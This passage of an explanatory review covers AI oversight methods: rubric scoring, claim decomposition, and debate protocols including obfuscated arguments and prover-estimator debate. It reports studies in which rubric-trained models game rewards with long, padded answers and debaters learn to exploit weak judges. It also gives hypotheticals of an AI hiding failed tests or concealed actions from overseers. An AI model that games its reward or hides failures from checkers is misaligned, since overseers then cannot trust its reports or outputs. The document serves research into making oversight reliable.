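n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out ones. In the example that is almost four times as many. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, which is roughly the situation in one of their tests on financial reports, it is 71 times as many. On a general knowledge test, estimates from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured with all the correct answers. But the estimates varied a great deal between three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

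Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from the known answers instead of recruiting specialists. Their experiments show that the statistics work when every "no" is right, but not how often real doctors or analysts would be right, or whether they would defer to an AI's answer if they saw it first.

The method also measures an AI's average accuracy but can't show that a particular answer is correct. Overseers can reject the AI's answer if it is the one that the specialist ruled out, but any other answer may still be wrong.

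Problems that cross the boundaries between fields would be harder to catch. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method for software faults, with each component's engineers confirming that the fault isn't in their part. However, when two components work correctly on their own but don't fit together, every engineer could honestly answer "no". Because the procedure asks only one of them about each fault, nobody would notice that the others would also have answered "no".

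## Scoring writing and other answers with checklists

A teacher who marks an essay separately for structure, evidence and grammar divides the judgement by criterion, much as Yin and colleagues do with their specialists. A language model does the same when it works through a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for a good answer. The assessor sees the whole work, but the overall judgement can still go wrong if the rubric leaves out something important, or when someone combines the separate verdicts.

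### From verdicts to a score

In the simplest scheme, each item k has a weight, w<sub>k</sub>, and an assessor decides whether the work satisfies it (s<sub>k</sub> = 1) or not (s<sub>k</sub> = 0). The score, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it, is the share of the total weight that the work earns:

R = Σ w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub> ÷ Σ w<sub>k</sub>.

The same number can also be a reward in training. A model writes several answers to a question, another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

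Suppose a rubric for stories has ten items with equal weights. Story A passes nine but fails coherence, because its hero dies in the second scene and hosts a dinner in the fifth. Story B holds together but has a dull title and some spelling mistakes, so it fails two items. Most readers would prefer B, but A gets the higher score unless the rule changes:

| Rule | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
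| Plain sum | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coherence has weight 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Failing coherence is a veto | 0 | 0.80 |
| Extra item, "Is it a good story?", with weight 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The same extra item with weight 3 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Giving coherence a heavier weight puts B first only if the weight is large enough. A veto always puts B first here, but one wrong verdict on coherence can then reduce a good story's score to zero. Adding a coherence item also brings back the judgement of the whole story that the checklist was supposed to replace.

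Examiners in law already use something like a veto. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a Polish study of an exam for a procurement appeals board. An AI judge given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for "cardinal errors", mistakes serious enough to fail an answer whatever else it gets right. A veto in the rubric might have caught these errors, but nobody tested one, and examiners disagree about which errors should count as cardinal.

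### Fourteen tests for a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known checklist for fiction, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which is adapted from an older test of creative thinking. Eight writing experts helped to produce its 14 yes-or-no tests, and a story's score is the number it passes. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 12 stories by professional writers and 36 by language models, with three experts judging each story.

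The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%, depending on the model. Experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Their totals agreed better, with a correlation of 0.69, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as support for adding the tests up. But the gap between the professionals and the models was large, so experts who could tell the two groups apart would have given similar totals even if they disagreed about which of the professionals' stories was best.

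Agreement also varied from test to test. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappas of 0.66 for theme, 0.44 for voice and only 0.27 for coherence. Such low agreement makes it hard to justify using coherence as a veto. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a later benchmark, keeps only the tests on which the experts' agreement was at least 0.4 and an AI judge performed acceptably. This rule makes its scores easier to reproduce but excludes coherence, which most readers want in a story.

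In 2023, the verdicts of three AI judges had almost no correlation with the experts'. Newer models still do poorly when they simply assign scores. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), when models scored the text directly, their agreement with people was 0.25 on the Torrance items for originality and 0.21 on those for elaboration. Agreement rose to 0.62 and 0.65 with the paper's own method, in which one model extracts evidence from the text before others judge it.

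Narrow questions can be easier for AI judges than broad ones. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compares an AI judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The judge and the reviewers agreed in 63.3% of pairs on which text followed its instructions better, but in only 40% on which was better creative writing. The pattern was different for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). The best AI judge matched the experts' overall preference 75.3% of the time, but when the experts said that a plan satisfied a particular rubric item, AI judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. The AI judges were stricter than the experts, perhaps because they gave less credit for partly meeting an item.

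### What readers like beyond the list

A rubric may miss part of what makes a story good, even if every item is judged correctly. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that a weighted sum must miss something because the qualities of a story affect each other. For example, a character's psychology shapes the plot, and the plot limits the tone. They offer little evidence beyond the failure of their own elaborate scoring scheme.

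Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested something close to this argument. They collected 2.8 million texts along with signs of what people thought of them, such as votes, prizes and publication. AI systems searched for rubric items that would predict these preferences, and a judge that could read the full text scored it on each item. One model then predicted people's preferences from the item scores alone, while another could also use the text.

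On stories from a Reddit writing forum, the model with 144 rubric items ranked a preferred story above a less preferred one 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model that also read the text managed 79.2%. The rubric therefore captured

(66.5 − 50) ÷ (79.2 − 50) = 57%

of what was predictable about readers' votes. More items would hardly have helped, since Spangher and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 66.8%. The model with the text may have used some irrelevant clues, and they put the share that the items miss at between 34% and 43%.

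Spangher and colleagues also tried letting the items affect each other, including in pairs, but this did not improve the predictions. So Zou and Xu's explanation doesn't seem to be the main one. The list apparently left out qualities that its items couldn't capture in any combination. When two people examined texts that scored much higher with the full model than with the rubric, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could recognise these qualities but often found them hard to describe further.

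The gap depends on whose preferences the rubric has to match. Rubrics predicted which stories experts chose for best-of lists as well as the full model did, though such choices tended to be harder to predict by any method. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an AI judge's scores for novelty predicted which of two texts expert readers preferred. Its scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted ordinary readers' preferences but not experts', so a rubric with fixed weights can't suit both groups.

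### Lawyers who graded in two ways

The most direct comparison of itemised and holistic grading by people comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three versions with an expert-written rubric or chose the better one in each pair. The 51 lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

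| | Rubric | Comparing whole works |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers together | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubric took more than twice as long and barely recovered the intended order. Two versions got the same points in about three quarters of item comparisons, so most items didn't help tell them apart.

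Part of the lawyers' success may have come from preferring longer documents, since the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had weaker versions rewritten to reverse the length difference. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applies to all the comparisons, only about 6 of the lawyers' 16.9 points above chance remain, close to the rubric's 4.2. But a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer, so some of the preference for length may have been good judgement.

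The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers with the rubric judged separate items and scored each document by itself, while the others saw two documents side by side. Seeing two works together can help a great deal. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that painting experts agreed more when they compared works than when they scored them, and that the difference was largest for overall quality.

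*CriterAlign* (2026) helps to separate the two effects. It tested AI judges that predict which of two coding answers people prefer. Scoring each answer on separate items and adding up the results was right 47.5% to 49.6% of the time, while one overall comparison was right 60.4% of the time. A method that compared the two answers on each item did slightly better, at 61.8%. For code, then, judging by items did not reduce accuracy when the judge could compare the answers directly.

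### Where checklists help

Scoring by overall impression also has problems. Nagl describes a mock exam in Germany in which 15 or 16 people graded each script using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on an 18-point scale. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 among graders who had one.

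Graders can agree closely and still give an unfair grade. A law student may reach a defensible answer in a way the rubric's author never considered, and graders who stick to the rubric would all mark it down. Still, the student can see which item they lost points on and object to it, which is difficult with a single overall grade.

Rubrics also help AI graders. According to Nagl, when GPT-5 received the sample solution and the grading scheme, its agreement with human graders rose from 0.58 to 0.91 on German public-law exams and from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams. In a study of four American law exams, the professor's rubric also improved GPT-5's grading, but scoring every rubric item separately worked no better than using the rubric to give one overall grade, so the benefit there seems to have come from telling the grader what to look for.

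Ratings of separate items aren't always independent, because people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated AI answers. Raters are instructed to check facts when they rate "correctness", but in a sample of 90 answers, the correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings of overall helpfulness.

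This makes some good results for checklists harder to interpret. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared speech recordings on five qualities and also said which was better overall. An equally weighted sum of the five predicted their overall choice 93.0% of the time for English and Japanese, and 82.6% for English and Spanish. The five qualities may cover most of what matters in a recording, or people may have decided which recording they liked and then rated the qualities to match.

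Checklists have a clearer advantage when the task is already a list of requirements. If a user asks for a 200-word summary with three headings and no jargon, each requirement is easy to check separately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models follow instructions substantially more reliably when trained with checklists made for each instruction than when trained with rewards based on overall quality.

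### When a model learns from the checklist

A model trained on rubric scores may learn to earn points without improving its answers, whereas a human writer who never sees the rubric has no reason to write for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to answer medical questions. Its score for covering rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors to judge whether an answer suits the person asking, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to see a doctor.

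The reward explains much of this. The researchers edited 300 answers from the untrained model and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for one serious failure with many easy points, which is the problem of story A on a larger scale.

The researchers then kept the wording of every item and changed only how the items were combined:

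| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 |
| Groups of items that earn points only if all hold | 34.9 |
| One overall score with the whole list in view | 36.7 |

Grouping the items or scoring them together recovered roughly a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing the item scores caused part of it. But with either method, the model still ended well below where it had started.

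Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied went to items that check whether an answer contains something, and only 8.6% to items about avoiding errors or unwanted material. After a model was trained on medical questions, three strong AI judges with the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should include but cannot list every way an answer might mislead.

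The quality of the judge also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned medical points that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit for an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one.

Creative writing was an exception to this pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a plain sum raised the separate quality score for writing by 16.0 points, and two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's texts. The researchers don't know why, though the trained model may have worked the extra material into its texts instead of tacking it on. AI judges made all of these comparisons, and they can agree poorly with people about creative quality. Even so, the result goes against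 the idea that creative work must suffer most from being judged in pieces.

Developers can also check whether satisfying an item makes an answer better. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) proposes pairing each verdict on an item with a judgement of the answer's overall quality by an assessor who doesn't know the item. Overseers could use this check on safety rubrics. If an item gives credit for mentioning limitations in a report, for example, a model could learn to add a standard paragraph of limitations to every report, including those in which it hides a serious one.

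### Checking an answer one claim at a time

Fact-checkers often split an answer into single claims and look up each one. George and Stuhlmüller found that this helped ChatGPT much more than GPT-4. Later results conflict on whether it helps.

*CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims improved a small model's results on all five of its tests, by amounts ranging from 0.2 percentage points for claims that were already simple to 25.8 points for complex scientific ones. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from splitting, at two to four times the cost. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four models did 7.25 to 15.5 points better on one set of questions when they judged the whole answer instead of its parts. Most of that difference came from answers that the reference material supported only in part. Splitting the answers worked better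 on another set, TruthfulQA.

Whether splitting helps seems to depend on the evidence the assessor receives with each subclaim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that accuracy, measured by F1, rose by about six points when each subclaim came with its own evidence. Repeating the evidence for the original claim made almost no difference on the same data, and on another dataset splitting lowered the score by almost seven points. The choice of subquestions also matters. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), subquestions made models worse at checking claims about numbers, mainly because some subquestions distracted the models from the central fact. The subtasks about gardening in Xu and colleagues' study had a similar fault.

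Claims can also lose their meaning outside their original text. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives the example "it happened on Jan 6, 2021", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" was. Replacing the pronoun solves that problem, but other gaps are harder to spot. Suppose an article says that a senator supports regulation, and the context shows that it means bank regulation. A fact-checker who sees only "the senator supports regulation" may find a speech against regulating healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, and that fact-checkers may not know whether it would until they have searched for evidence.

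Careful splitting can keep such losses small. *VetScore* (2026) examined 120 passages from answers about animal health and found problems in the splitting of 11. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and two left a reference unclear. Correcting the splits judged faulty barely changed the scores.

A fact-checker can also split a claim to search for evidence and still judge it as a whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence on who did what, when, where, why and how, then scores each passage it finds against the full claim. The searches are narrow, but the assessor keeps the context as long as the claim is short enough to consider all at once. This doesn't help with a claim that misleads by omission, because the omitted fact may not be in any of the passages.

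## Debate as a way to find the part that matters

Someone who knows a whole work can often notice what a few passages leave out, but the procedures described so far seldom give that person a reason to say so. Debate gives that reason to two AI systems that both know the work. They argue about it in front of a weaker judge, and each tries to show the judge whatever most damages the other's case. The judge still sees only a small part of the work, but an opponent chooses which part.

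### One path through the arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic game:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

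In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports, but Alice had a reason to mention them. Nobody lists everything relevant to the choice. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, loses, so the debate stays on the point both sides consider decisive.

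Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. The best first move depends on a tree of possible games that is far too large to examine, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about that move, because each player exploits the other's mistakes. Even a beginner can count the score at the end. In a debate, the tree consists of all possible arguments and counterarguments, and the debaters follow one path down it.

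Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. A judge who checked this directly would have to test over a million numbers. In a debate, Alice also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one split.

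Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one system's proposed solution is limited to NP, which is probably much smaller. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Whether real debates work depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

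### Two passages that conflict, and a tone that misleads

Suppose an AI has written a 200-page report on a safety test. On page 12 it writes that the tested system had no internet access, and on page 163 that the system downloaded a software package during the test. Checking every pair of pages for contradictions would take 19,900 comparisons, but in a debate, Bob quotes the two passages and the judge reads only those. Alice might reply that, according to page 40, the package came from a copy on the local network. Bob must then give up the point or show that page 40 is about a different package.

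This works only if the debaters can't falsify what they quote, which is also a condition in the original proposal. Bob has more freedom here than the second expert in Ought's film-review experiment, who could answer only with short quotes. But Bob still has to notice the contradiction, and if he and Alice are copies of the same model, they may both miss it.

A misleading tone is harder to deal with. Suppose every sentence in the report is true, but it describes three successful tests at length and mentions in a footnote that nine others failed. Bob can't win by disputing a single sentence. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), encountered this problem when they had people debate physics questions. Dishonest debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, and their opponents had to pick one claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add a question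 to every round about which overall answer is better, given all the answers in that round. An honest debater can choose that question and argue about what the claims imply.

This should work well for the safety report, because Bob can point out that nine of the twelve tests failed instead of arguing about tone, and the judge can check the footnote. It is less clear what he could do about a film review whose contempt is spread thinly over two pages. He could quote a sneer, but Alice could quote a compliment, and the judge would have to read much of the review to know which is typical.

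Irving and colleagues have a similar worry, that many judgements weigh several lines of evidence while a debate follows only one. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when the lines of evidence combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are unsure about other cases. In the formula for the quality of a story, addition is the case where only the a terms matter.

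### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong.

Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

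- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. But Bob can't say which is wrong unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A claim that the judge checks at random will almost certainly be correct.

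An honest argument can look the same to the judge. It may also have hundreds of steps, an error in any of which could ruin it, and a dishonest Bob can say that there must be an error somewhere. In some of the physics debates, the honest side could win only if the judge was at least 99% sure about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. The debaters can't always solve this by writing everything out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the version of a computation that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

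An obfuscated argument has a fault in one place, but nobody knows where to look. The dead mother in *The Blue Elephant* is a different problem, because anyone who compares those two scenes can see the fault. Obfuscated arguments affect iterated amplification too, because a tree of subquestions can include some that no copy of the model can answer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it.

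### Giving every part a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build on the second of these conditions. In their protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely a "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
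3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply a different probability from his earlier one, and Alice was right about the direction, she gains points and Bob loses them.
5. This continues until the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge, and the verdict is compared with Bob's last probability.

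Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a huge number has no factors. Both can run a quick test that shows it has some, but neither can find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob says one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice gains only if she can pick a range where he is badly wrong, which she can't do without knowing the factors. If she picks a range that is empty, Bob was off by only ten percentage points.

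The guarantee has two parts. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, d is the depth of the splitting, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power:

- An honest Alice who knows the answers and splits the question well receives, on average, at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.
- Against a suitable Bob, any Alice receives, on average, at most P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly.

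So Alice has to be right almost every time to earn the full amount. This holds on average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

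The first part of the guarantee also requires stability, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this definition in a July 2026 revision that corrects an error in the main theorem of their 2025 preprint.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same condition in a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim and says which parts are true. Bob can show that the claim is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or he can pick a part at random and continue with that. These examples show how the chance of finding an error depends on the claim, if the claim is false:

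| Alice's claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that a random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug (she says 66 do) | 17 | at least 26% |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug (she says 50 do) | 1 | at least 2% |
| No two pages of a 200-page report conflict | 1 | at least 0.005% |

The sensitivity, ρ, is one divided by the last column, so it is about 4 for the first claim, 50 for the second and 19,900 for the third. Over d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and 191 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching the claim at least once. This guarantee holds for every question, unlike the earlier one.

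Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only for verdicts. The weakest-link rule that Ought used for film reviews is as sensitive as a rule can be, since one bad step overturns the whole claim.

The limit matters most when Bob can find an error only by trying parts one after another. If he can read all 200 pages and notice the contradiction about internet access, he can go straight to it in an ordinary debate. But if he finds nothing, the judge's only evidence that the report is consistent is that Bob found no error. Under the stable protocols, Alice couldn't defend the claim that the report is consistent, even if it were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this kind of loss because their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and it is safer to reject both.

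### Is the tone of a review stable?

Many impressions of a whole work are probably stable. If a review is hostile because 66 of its 99 sentences are hostile, misreading a few of them doesn't change the overall impression. A resentment that builds through dozens of small remarks in a novel is similarly stable.

Other qualities are very unstable. One contradiction can stop a plot from making sense. A last line that reveals the narrator was joking reverses the meaning of everything before it. The claim that an AI agent's log shows no sign of it hiding its actions is as unstable as the claim about the 200 pages, because one hidden transfer makes it false.

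For tone, however, the protocols need more than stability. Correct answers about the parts must settle the question about the whole, and a person must be able to judge the smallest parts. "What a triumph" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on the rest of the review. Alice could claim that the sentence is sarcastic in light of the whole review, but the judge would then need the whole review to check one sentence.

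Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss literary tone, and they leave open which real questions have stable divisions. They hope that questions in empirical science often do, since conclusions there rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument.

### Judges who haven't read the text

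In some debate experiments, the judge could easily answer the question after reading the material but hasn't seen it. In others, the judge can see everything relevant but lacks the knowledge or ability to assess it. An opposing debater who points to the right passage should help mostly in the first kind of experiment.

The original paper included an experiment of this first kind with pictures of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a false digit at the start, which suggests that much of the gain came from making that debater commit to one digit.

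An early test with people had a disappointing result. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotes. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All the workers could open the story, but some also saw the quotes, and others saw both the quotes and the arguments.

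Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotes, which they could click to check in context. Adding the arguments had no clear benefit. The selection of passages therefore seems to have helped, but not the advocacy. Jain and colleagues similarly found that evidence without a verdict helped raters more than an AI's conclusions did.

However, the writers couldn't answer each other, so this was hardly a debate. Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need several turns, in which each side can point out what is wrong with the other's argument. A wrong answer backed by real quotes can look convincing until someone supplies a relevant quote that was left out.

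Later experiments had better results. In a 2023 study by Michael and others, debate worked better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer with no opponent. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that debaters optimised to be more persuasive helped the judges more. In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of it came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge.

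### Judges who lack the skill

Results are less consistent when nothing is hidden from the judge. A 2024 study by Kenton and others found weak effects or none. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

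The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
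| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it added little. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic, and took its disagreement itself as evidence. In the successful pairs, judges checked the critic's claims and accepted fewer wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

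Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that debaters need several turns to find the decisive point. But a program that gives the wrong output for one input is wrong, whatever its defender replies. A dispute about emphasis or tone may need more turns.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people, which had 507 participants. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, saw copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over the two statements, and then chose again. The debaters knew more than the participants but had no text that the participants couldn't see. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief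 about the technology.

In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of about nine points could easily be chance. The debate group also started unusually low, and some of its improvement might have happened anyway. But two other groups read debates before discussing the question, and the percentages for all three together imply a rise from about 48% to 59%. That is reasonable evidence that debate helps people a little, though they were still wrong about two times in five.

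Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In the group that deliberated together, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Combining separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that knows little can switch from a correct answer to the wrong one when given a good argument for it.

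In both 2026 trials the judge read the entire exchange, so the trials test whether an opponent is useful, not whether people can trust a verdict reached by repeatedly splitting a claim. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates did involve repeated splitting, and obfuscated arguments appeared in them.

Researchers have also begun to use debate in training, where both sides can adapt to the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and others found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
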